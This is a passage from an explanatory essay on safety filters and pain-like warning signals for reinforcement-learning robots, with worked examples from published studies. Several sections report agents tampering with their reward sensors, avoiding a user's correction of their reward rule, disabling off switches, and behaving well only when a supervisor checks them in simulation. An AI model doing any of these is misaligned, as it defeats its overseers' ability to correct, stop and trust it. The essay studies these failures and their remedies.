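| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training. A few remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the software could always find a solution. The filter had little effect on the final score. The best filtered policy beat the best unfiltered one by less than 4 points, and scores typically varied by about 14.

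With a weak penalty, the drone depended on the filter so heavily that it could barely do the task without it. At a penalty weight of 10, it scored the same with and without the filter, but its results varied much more without it. Every policy broke the limits when the filter was removed, even those that scored well, though heavier penalties reduced the number of violations.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports even stronger dependence on the filter in teams of simulated robots that had to cross paths among obstacles. Robots trained behind a filter with a standard learning algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. They still reached all their goals, so they had learned the task but relied on the filter to avoid collisions.

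One cause is the confusion between proposals described above. Another is that a good filter keeps robots out of near-collisions, so they never learn what to do in one. Gadipudi and colleagues address both causes. Their robots learn only from the actions they carried out. The software also generates situations in which robots are about to collide, calculates what the filter would do, and trains the policy to do the same, so no robot has to enter these situations during training.

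They tested each part separately, first with the three robots used in training and then with sixteen, a number the policy had never encountered.

| Training method | Collisions, three robots | Collisions, sixteen robots | Goals reached, sixteen robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Copying the filter only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
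| Executed actions and copying | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

The collision figures are percentages of episodes. Most of the safety comes from copying the filter. Learning from reward as well helps more robots reach their goals but leads to more collisions in large teams.

Across all training set-ups, policies that sensed only what was nearby had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. This is a strong result, although a true rate of one collision in 600 episodes could still produce it by luck. Policies that could observe the whole scene had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded set-up. On real drones, 17 of 18 flights without a filter went as planned.

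Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small copying errors don't build up. In the wall example, suppose the policy never exceeds the barrier function's speed limit by more than 0.05 m/s. With α at 0.5, the robot can then overshoot the safe line by at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 m, however long it drives, so a margin of just over 10 cm prevents a collision. The proof applies to robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, such as the drones, the researchers relied on tests. Also, low training error implies low collision risk only if the invented situations cover those the robots actually meet.

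### Should the filter stay?

Most of this work treats the filter as a permanent part of the system. Alshiekh and colleagues leave the shield on even when they punish unsafe proposals, because training doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making them. Saunders and colleagues found another reason to keep the filter when their Pong agent continued learning after it had mastered the game. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still drifted between one in a billion and 30%. Agents that received only a large penalty for catastrophes never stopped causing them. A filter does not prevent the forgetting that intrinsic fear was meant to cure, but it blocks the catastrophic actions that would result.

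A permanent filter doesn't have to reduce performance either. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the filter is permissive enough, an agent can train and work behind it, without any information about it, and eventually do as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. The theorem is about performance after unlimited training, so it doesn't conflict with the experiments in which penalizing interventions helped. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps one filter throughout, so that robots learn tactics that rarely trigger it.

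The reasons for removing the filter are mostly practical. A central filter for twenty robots needs every robot's position and intended action. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, it took 16.9 milliseconds per step, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds and needed no communication. A robot that relies on its filter is also unprotected if the filter fails or if someone, possibly the robot itself, switches it off.

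These aims are compatible on a single robot, where a filter takes little computation. An engineer can train the policy to need the filter as little as possible and still leave the filter on. Removing it makes more sense for large teams, where the filter may be too slow or depend on unreliable communication, but the evidence supports this only when the policy has been deliberately trained to work without it. Training behind a filter and then removing it without that preparation gave some of the worst results in these experiments.

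### Learning the filter from experience

The filters that come with a proof all need a model, which many robots don't have. Some recent methods learn the filter instead. *FAITH* (2026) trains a network to estimate how safe an action is, a backup policy to keep the robot safe, and a filter to correct the task policy's actions. All three learn from a store of experience that keeps old accidents and close calls, so they don't forget what is dangerous as the robot improves. The task policy learns only from the task reward, so its training doesn't have to trade reward against safety.

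A learned filter can easily become too cautious or too lax. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its design on a cart that has to reach a target while balancing a pole. Without one term in the training objective, the filter still worked but restricted the cart more than necessary, so the cart did the task less well. Only the full set of design choices gave both good safety and good performance.

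Like an aversive signal, such a filter learns about danger from past failures, so it offers little protection against the first accident of a new kind. A robot that has only driven on dry floors would learn a filter that doesn't account for wet ones, and it would go over the edge of the wet dock just as the robot with the hand-written model did.

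## Does a warning signal have to hurt, and may the agent switch it off?

Brand concluded from the failure of his glove that a warning has to hurt and that the person it protects must not be able to switch it off. Both conclusions matter to anyone building an aversive signal into a machine because such a signal, unlike an action filter, protects an agent only if the agent acts on it.

### Pain that people do not mind

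Pain signals where a person is hurt and how badly, and it is also unpleasant. The signal and the unpleasantness usually occur together, but brain damage, surgery and drugs can separate them. People with *pain asymbolia* report that they are in pain but do not mind it. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) note in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* that surgeons can produce the same state by removing a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex. They do this for patients with excruciating chronic pain, who afterwards say they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them.

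Gwern quotes a similar observation about morphine from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in 1978. Patients given the drug before an injury feel no pain, while those given it after the pain has begun often say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. Lobotomised patients describe their pain in much the same way.

A person can also find a sensation unpleasant without calling it pain. Gwern cites a case from the philosopher Nikola Grahek, in which a German man could not feel heat or pain normally on one side of his body after a stroke. When researchers applied enough heat to his arm, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling, but he would not call it burning or even slight pain.

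It is less clear what happens to people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Gwern writes that they maim and kill themselves, while Kolodny and colleagues say only that their behaviour is impaired. Neither gives numbers, and the brain damage that causes asymbolia may affect judgement in other ways.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes asymbolia in terms of reinforcement learning. Detecting pain is part of estimating the agent's state, while minding it corresponds to learning and choosing actions. A robot with asymbolia would thus observe the reading from its damage sensor but receive no penalty for it. The simulated arm that observed its joint sensors without being penalized for their readings was in this position, and it did well because straining a joint also made it miss the target.

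So Brand was right that information about damage is not enough by itself, but the motive to act on it doesn't have to come from the warning. The people who wore pressure-sensing insoles already wanted to keep their feet, and a painless buzz was enough for them.

### Pain as a check on planning

People can dismiss a computer pop-up once they have considered it. Gwern asks why pain doesn't work like that, and answers with a thought experiment from the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella. Morsella imagined a mind for which running across burning sand to reach water would feel good, because running is the best available plan.

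Gwern objects that the plan may be wrong. The sand may be hotter than expected, or there may be no water. A mind that enjoyed whatever its plan recommended would have no reason to reconsider until its feet were ruined. Pain depends on the state of the body, not on the plan, so it keeps counting against a bad plan no matter how good the forecast looks.

Suppose a robot predicts that crossing a hot surface in ten steps will earn 20 points and cause 1 point of damage per step, for a net gain of 10 points. After four steps, its sensors measure 4 points of damage per step. At that rate, the remaining six steps would cause 24 points of damage, more than the 20-point reward. The robot leaves the surface if it uses the measured damage, but keeps going if it uses its original forecast.

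Gwern compares this to a company, which can judge itself by any internal measure it likes, such as daily users, but goes bankrupt if it never makes a profit. Bankruptcy is a slow test that the company cannot override. Death is the equivalent test for animals, and pain is a faster version that they can survive. Other reasons can outweigh pain, though people cannot remove it from the decision. They put up with it to exercise or get vaccinated, and a few have sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives.

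This is a good argument for a signal that comes from the body and always enters the calculation. A number in a robot's software can meet both conditions. Gwern goes further and says the motivation *is* the feeling of pain, as an itch is a sensation joined to an urge to scratch. If so, a robot with the right kind of motivation would feel pain too, but that conclusion follows from how Gwern defines pain, not from the patients' reports.

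### Pain as a price

Kolodny and colleagues, by contrast, observe that a self-driving car can learn to avoid danger without feeling anything, and that a reflex can pull a hand away from a thorn without any need for pain. They therefore look for a function that only felt pain might serve.

Their answer borrows from the study of animal signals. Chicks in a nest beg noisily for food. Begging uses energy, so it is most worthwhile for the chick that needs food most, which helps keep the signal reliable. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that possible plans compete in a similar way inside the brain. Each plan has a store of confidence, built up by past success. To take control, a plan must first sacrifice some of this confidence, the same amount for every plan. They propose that pain is this sacrifice.

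They use the example of someone reaching into a bramble for blackberries. Suppose the plan to push on has 5 units of confidence, a less successful plan has 2, and the thorns take away 3. Only the first plan has enough to go ahead, which leaves it with 2 units. Sweet berries might restore 4 units, but if the berries are sour, the plan stays at 2 and doesn't have enough for the next bramble.

They acknowledge a weakness in their argument, which is that the brain might do just as well by suppressing plans that turn out badly, without any felt pain. Animals may at first have regulated their behaviour this way, and once pain had evolved, it may have been impossible for evolution to remove it. They predict that certain brain circuits track confidence separately from reward, and that pain depletes this confidence. The paper reports no experiment or simulation that tests this. It suggests that engineers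 could penalise risky plans in advance, but gives no reason to think that the penalty must hurt.

### Can a designer get rid of the negative numbers?

There is a simple mathematical reply to the claim that a warning has to be a punishment. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, considers an agent that always lives for T steps. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, the total becomes

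Σ (rₜ + c) = Tc + Σ rₜ

Adding a constant c to every reward over a fixed number of steps T raises every policy's total by the same amount, Tc, so the best policy stays the best. Suppose a robot works a ten-step shift and loses 1 point per step if it handles its joints carefully, or 2 if it doesn't. The totals are −10 and −20. Adding 3 to every reward changes them to 20 and 10. Every reward is now positive, but the robot still earns 10 points more by being careful.

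The argument fails if the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. In the lava grid from *ROSARL*, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 at a goal 30 steps away, and loses 1 in lava, which ends the episode. An agent that enters the lava soon enough therefore loses fewer points than one that walks to the goal.

| Added to every step | Walk to the goal | Step into lava at once | Wander for 100 steps |
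|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | −1 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −0.8 | 10 |

The best choice is different in each row. Adding 0.1 makes the goal a better choice than the lava, and adding 0.2 makes wandering forever the best choice. Tomasik similarly argues that an agent whose rewards are all negative would try to end its life early, and one whose rewards are all positive would try to prolong it.

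If a designer also credited the agent with the constant for the steps it misses by ending an attempt early, the original ranking would return, and stepping into the lava would again be best.

The argument also assumes that the agent adds rewards and punishments into one total. MaxPain learns separate values from positive and negative outcomes, and the Pavlovian model learns fear only from punishments. If a designer made every reward positive, neither would have any negative outcomes to learn from.

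A designer also can't simply replace punishment for injury with a reward for recovering from it. Tomasik credits the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert with the objection that such an agent would seek out danger in order to be rewarded for returning to safety. An aversive signal has to make harmful actions worth less than the alternatives, but its value doesn't have to be negative, and the mathematics doesn't require the agent to suffer.

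### Valuing the reading or the thing it measures

Brand's second conclusion came from Charles, who disconnected the shock coil when it got in his way. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an artificial agent would have a reason to do something similar. They draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A small one for a robot with a damage sensor has two routes from action to reward:

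- action → condition of the joint → sensor reading → reward
- action → condition of the sensor → sensor reading → reward

The designer wants the robot to use the first route and look after its joint. But interfering with the sensor, the second route, also leads to reward, so the robot may have a reason to do it. That reason can exist only if a route runs from the robot's actions through the sensor to its reward, and even then it may not exist.

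As one remedy, Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the latest reading. Suppose a job is worth 10 points but would do 15 points of damage to the joint. The robot would still predict that damage if it silenced the sensor.

| Plan | Reward based on the reading | Reward based on the believed damage |
|---|---|---|
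| Stop work | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on with the sensor working | −5 | −5 |
| Carry on with the sensor silenced | 10 | −5 |

The first robot does best by silencing its sensor, but the second gains nothing from doing so because it still expects the damage. The second design works only if the robot's observations give it enough information about its joint and the software that calculates the reward can interpret the robot's beliefs correctly.

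An agent might also change the rule that turns readings into reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a faulty rule that rewards rocks. A user will correct the rule if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by changing the rule to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both.

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with a solution in which the agent judges its plans by its current rule, so it gains nothing from a more generous rule later. But an agent that foresees the user correcting its rule has a reason to avoid the user, because after the correction it would stop collecting rocks. The agent behaves as intended only if it also plans as though its current rule will guide all its later actions. It then neither changes the rule nor avoids the user, and ends up collecting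 diamonds.

The drawback of that indifference is that an agent with no reason to resist changes to its rule also has no reason to protect the rule from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protection or correction matters more. Their results rely on the rule affecting the world only through the agent's actions, which may not be the case if people can see the rule and respond to it.

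These designs remove the reason to silence a warning, but an agent that gives too little weight to damage will still accept it. They might not have saved Charles's hand, because he may have understood the danger and decided that the bolt was worth it.

### Why some agents ignore interruptions

Stopping a robot that is in danger can teach it the wrong behavior. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, even though its owner would rather it fetched boxes.

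An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. After enough experience, it should act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it shouldn't try to avoid or cause interruptions.

Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

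Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Suppose going outside earns nothing in itself, γ is 0.9, and the task ends when the robot comes back in. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is better than sorting. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the shutdowns, and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is worse than sorting. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by using the action the robot's own policy would have chosen, which brings the value back to 0.9.

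The robot would never learn what a box is worth if someone stopped it every time it went outside, so the proof requires some interruptions to fail during learning, with the failures becoming rarer over time. The guarantee is about what the agent learns in the long run and does not cover every kind of agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification.

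Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an idealised agent, too powerful for any computer to run, can be made safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down, but it doesn't show how to build one that won't resist.

### The same indifference can make an agent neglect itself

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained four kinds of agent in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent could disable its off switch before a supervisor could stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky, a stand-in for self-damage that gave a small reward but then made many of the agent's movements random.

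| Agent | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, corrected to ignore interruptions | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (keep whichever policies score best) | Yes | No |

No agent responded correctly to both a supervisor's intervention and its own drunken stumbling. In each case the agent does something other than what it chose, and the learning rule treats the two the same way. A rule that ignores interventions therefore also ignores stumbles, so an agent that tolerates its off switch may also fail to detect that it is damaging its own body.

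A designer can treat shutdowns and damage differently by choosing which action the software records. For a shutdown, the software can record the action that was carried out, and Q-learning then ignores the interference. For damage, it can record the action the agent chose. The stumble then counts as a consequence of that choice, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the interference depends on what the agent chooses at that moment and not on its policy as a whole.

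Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor who checked the agent's behaviour in a simulation before letting it do a real task. The agents trained by evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit a flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agents tried to exploit the flaw in both and were stopped every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agents are preferable even though they earned less, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

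### The price of a signal nobody can override

Gwern argues that people must not be able to turn off pain because they plan too badly to be trusted with that control. The obvious drawback is chronic pain, which continues even when it no longer protects them.

False alarms are another drawback, and a well-designed alarm will produce many of them. Kolodny and colleagues cite the "smoke detector principle", that an occasional false alarm is better than a missed fire. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for a false alarm and 100 for an undetected injury. The alarm is worth sounding whenever the chance of injury is above about 1%, and close to that threshold about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. Brand's patients could ignore false alarms, but a robot that couldn't would have to stop for every one, and a broken sensor might stop it permanently.

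Animals' nervous systems can reduce pain, and Kolodny and colleagues cite evidence that one chemical system for doing so may be more than half a billion years old. But people cannot stop pain at will. When chronic pain becomes unbearable, the decision to cut the nerve connection involves a surgeon as well as the patient.

Similarly, a robot's software might reduce the signal when the robot has good evidence that the danger has passed, but only the owner could switch the signal off. The owner would then have to tell false alarms from real ones, which Brand's patients often could not do.

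### Is it wrong to give a machine an aversive signal?

An aversive signal may be felt even if it doesn't have to be. Tomasik argues that even the simple learning agents of 2014 deserved a very small amount of moral concern. In his view, sentience comes in degrees, and reinforcement learning is a simplified version of something that matters to an animal's wellbeing. He guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more per update than a learning program, but admits that he made up the number. He argues that even someone who thinks a mind is either conscious or not should allow some chance that such programs have experiences.

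Tomasik's earlier essay on Reducing Suffering describes a program that learns to balance a pole. It receives a reward of 0 while the pole is upright, −1 when it tilts and −1,000 when it falls, and it repeats the task hundreds of times. Doing this to an animal would be cruel. But adding 1,000 to each reward would give 1,000, 999 and 0 without changing the best policy in a task of fixed length. Tomasik finds it absurd that this change could turn suffering into happiness.

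This weakens his own advice to train agents with rewards instead of punishments. He recognises the problem and suggests that the difference may lie in whether an agent is seeking something or avoiding it, though he admits that this is often unclear too. A program that learns to balance a pole, for example, could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. His other suggestions, adapted from the rules for animal experiments, don't depend on this distinction. Researchers can use fewer learning agents, or use other methods where those work equally well.

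Companies now disagree publicly about the welfare of far more capable systems. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

If Suleyman is right, a designer can choose an aversive signal purely by how well it protects. A designer who shares Anthropic's uncertainty has a reason to follow Tomasik's advice and use fewer learning agents, although no one can tell from the reward numbers alone whether an agent suffers. Tomasik expected that if learning agents suffer, most of the suffering would come from the goals their designers build in, and much less from cruel owners.

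## Can either approach protect other people?

An aversive signal normally measures harm to the agent that carries it. A robot that senses strain in its joints will learn to avoid straining them, but the signal doesn't change when the robot runs over a cat. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that methods such as intrinsic fear can keep an agent from getting trapped or damaged, but don't stop it from damaging its surroundings unless the reward accounts for that.

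In people, feeling pain seems to be linked to responding to other people's pain, since many of us wince when we see someone get hurt. A popular theory is that the observer's brain simulates the injury with its own pain system. If so, people who have never felt pain should be bad at recognising it in others.

### Recognising pain without having felt it

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether people with congenital insensitivity to pain can recognize pain in others. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) gives the details. The 12 patients showed no discomfort when researchers pricked them, pinched them or exposed their skin to 0°C and 50°C. They then read about events such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt another person. Their ratings matched those of a large control group.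 They were also about as likely as the controls to see pain in people's faces.

When the patients watched video clips of accidents in which nobody's face or voice showed pain, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, they gave lower and more variable ratings than the controls and had weaker emotional reactions. Unlike the controls' judgements, theirs also depended strongly on how empathetic they were in general, according to a questionnaire.

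Danziger and two other colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls as they watched injuries and pained faces. ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes their prediction that the patients would show less activity in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, two regions associated with pain. But *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both regions responded in the patients too. Empathy scores correlated with activity in areas used for taking another person's perspective, but only in the patients. They may have worked out what the injured person was feeling, perhaps from their own experience of grief or rejection.

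The scans don't show that the patients shared anyone's pain. Radiology Business' *The ‘pain matrix’ may only be peripherally related to pain* describes two people with the condition whose brains responded to a pinprick in the same way as those of four healthy volunteers, so activity in these regions is poor evidence that someone is in pain.

Researchers have also tried temporarily dulling pain in people who normally feel it, with mixed results. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports the effect its title describes. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, 45 people received a placebo gel that made one hand less sensitive, and they felt no less empathy for other people's injuries to the same hand. More pain doesn't necessarily increase concern for others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in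 People with Spinal Cord Injury* links chronic pain to a weaker inclination to help.

So people don't need to have felt pain to recognise it in someone who shows it. Having felt pain does seem to help when they see only the accident and not the person's reaction. A robot would probably do worse than the patients, because they had spent their lives hearing other people talk about pain.

### Imagining the other agent's place

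Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, give a robot a simple form of empathy. The robot learns ordinary values, Q, from its own rewards. It then imagines swapping places with another agent and uses the same values to estimate how good that position would be. A second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns towards this target:

β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ] + (1 − β) γ max Q(s″, a′)

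Here s′ is the new state, s″ is the same state with the two agents swapped, and β is the robot's selfishness. At β = 1 the robot considers only itself.

Suppose a robot can either corner a cat, which is worth 40 points to the robot, or keep its distance, which is worth 38. If the robot imagines itself in the cat's place, being cornered is worth only 10, while keeping apart is still worth 38. Ignoring discounting, a fully selfish robot corners the cat. At β = 0.5, which weights both perspectives equally, cornering is worth (40 + 10)/2 = 25 and keeping apart is worth 38, so the robot stays away.

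In the experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept working. When they collided, either could injure the other, depending on their positions. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they took longer to learn and survived for less time. An injured cat left the grid, so a robot that injured the cat also removed the only danger to itself.

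An ordinary DQN also injured fewer cats when it lost 100 points for each one it injured. A designer who anticipates a harm can therefore penalise it directly. Empathy is more useful for harms the designer did not anticipate, as long as the robot has learned that they are bad for itself.

That condition is a serious limitation. A robot that boiling water can't damage has no loss of its own to project onto a child. A robot can also project the wrong desires. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which wouldn't benefit a cat. *EMOTE* (2023), a later system that models another agent's values from the learner's own, still assumes that the two have analogous features.

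The cat experiment also avoided some practical problems. The researchers wrote the code that swapped the two positions, it worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight, and the cat was the only other agent. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting others signal when they have been badly hurt, so that the robot can learn where its empathy goes wrong.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

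An agent that recognises another's need doesn't necessarily have a reason to meet it. Yoshida and Man (2025) show this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with two simulated agents, only one of which can reach food. At each step, that agent either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step without food.

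An agent's *drive*, D, measures how far its body is from a healthy state, and the agent earns reward by reducing it. Here D is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man link the agents by adding half of the partner's drive to that of the agent with the food:

D = D(self) + 0.5 D(partner)

Suppose the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food carries a 10% chance that the agent's own energy drops, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. An agent that considers only its own drive therefore always eats. With the link, feeding the partner lowers the agent's drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.47, so passing the food is clearly better.

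The trained agents behaved accordingly. An agent that could observe its partner's energy but had no stake in it hardly ever shared food. A linked agent that couldn't observe its partner's energy often passed food, whether or not the partner needed it. An agent with both the link and the information shared mostly when its partner's energy was low.

In a second experiment, the agent had to carry food across a small grid and infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, similar to a facial expression. It learned to read expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. The table shows the average number of steps before an episode ended. Episodes ended early if either agent's energy left the safe range.

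| Connection to the partner | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the inferred energy, no link | 342 | 295 |
| Linked drives only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Linked agents did fairly well even with an untrained reader, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and could not fully explain. Results with an untrained reader also varied widely between runs.

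This way of reading expressions works because both agents show their energy in the same way, whereas a robot and a person do not. Even between people, expressions can mislead. The children who faked pain after football tackles would have fooled such an agent, and the scalded woman on the psychiatric ward would have seemed fine to it. An agent that responds only to expressions might also learn to stop people from showing distress, much as Charles silenced his glove.

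### Penalising lost options

A third approach ignores what others feel and penalises the agent for changing what is possible afterwards. In *attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the agent has a main task and a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. It loses points if an action changes how well it could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. Its score for action a in state s is

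R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the main task, Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Going straight through breaks the vase and earns 1 point. Going around it takes longer and earns 0.9. The robot has three auxiliary goals. For simplicity, the penalty applies once to the whole trip.

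| | Do nothing | Through the vase | Round the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could earn by arranging flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Could earn by dusting the vase | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Could earn by sweeping the floor | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total change | 0 | 22 | 1 |
| Total change ÷ 30 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Score with λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The robot goes round, although nobody gave it a rule against breaking vases. If λ were below about 0.14, it would still go straight through.

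The auxiliary goals in this example were convenient because two of them need a vase. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grid worlds. In one test, a person paced across the agent's route and disappeared if the agent bumped into them. An ordinary agent walked into the person, while the penalised agent reached its goal without a collision.

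Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure called *relative reachability*, which averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world. Breaking a hundred vases therefore counts for more than breaking one. A simpler rule based only on whether the agent can return to the earlier state would give both the maximum penalty.

Neither measure detects suffering, so neither penalizes pain that leaves no lasting trace in the agent's model of the world. The penalty protected the person in the grid because their disappearance changed which states the agent could reach. If the agent had hurt them and they had walked on as before, it could still have reached the same states, and the penalty would have been close to zero.

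### When doing nothing counts as safe

The penalty also depends on which state the agent's effects are compared with. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. Agents penalised for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change.

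Comparing the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevents both mistakes, if the software also accounts for delayed effects.

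However, inaction then always has a penalty of zero, even when it is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

The same rule gives an agent no reason to rescue anyone. In another test by Turner and colleagues, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent is supposed to leave it alone. That is right if the person is waiting for a delivery. If the pallet were about to crush them, stopping it would still count as a change, so the agent would need a separate reason to step in.

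Overman and Bayati (2026) add in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method has no principled way to choose λ, so their version raises λ after bad outcomes and lowers it after good ones.

### Force and speed limits near people

An external constraint can count harm to bystanders directly, as the delivery robot's injury budget did, without the robot having to simulate being the bystander. But someone has to define the harm, and a device has to detect it. Safety rules for factory robots show what this involves.

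*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. The standard now includes limits on force, pressure and speed that had been in a separate technical specification since 2016. The robot itself feels nothing, but these limits are based on human pain and include thresholds for 29 regions of the body.

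One method allows contact but limits its force. A robot's own sensors can help, because a collision exerts the same force on the robot as on the person. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that withdrawal reflexes could make it safer for people to work beside robots without barriers, and that a lasting pain-like signal could warn of a damaged shell with sharp edges. But the force threshold has to be low enough to protect a human hand, and a robot that learned only from damage to its own steel arm would set it far too high.

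The other method prevents contact by slowing the robot as a person approaches. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest safe speed:

v = √( v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C) ) − aT − v_h

In their experiments, the person's assumed speed v_h is 1.6 m/s, the robot's braking a is 2.5 m/s², its reaction time T is 0.15 seconds, and the minimum separation C is 25 cm. The current distance is d.

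| Distance to the person | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s |

When a person is 1 m away, the robot needs 0.38 seconds to react and stop. In that time the person covers 60 cm and the robot 15 cm, leaving 25 cm between them. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover more than a metre and hit the robot before it stopped.

The rule can also make a robot very slow. In a simulation lasting just over four hours, a robot that followed it finished 41 rounds of picking up and placing objects. Parma and colleagues replaced the rule with a control barrier function that uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will come while the robot brakes. With a version that let it swerve, the robot finished 994 rounds, but it strayed far from its planned path and could have hit nearby equipment. A second version limited the swerving and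 reduced the average deviation by 63%.

All of these limits work only if the system detects the person. Parma and colleagues used a camera that tracks 18 points on the body and a radar sensor to double-check the person's position. If both missed someone behind a stack of boxes, the robot would keep moving at full speed.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard also doesn't cover medical robots, service robots that deal with the public, or consumer robots for the home. The designer of a kitchen robot would have to decide separately how hard the robot may bump into a toddler and how it will detect one.

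## Which protections do language-model agents have, and how have they failed?

Agents built on language models act through software instead of motors. The model writes text, and a surrounding program turns some of it into actions, such as running code, sending an email or paying a bill. The program then gives the model the results. Limits on force and speed don't help here, but developers still use both general approaches. They train the model to avoid harm, and they restrict what the surrounding program will let it do.

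### Training a model to avoid harm

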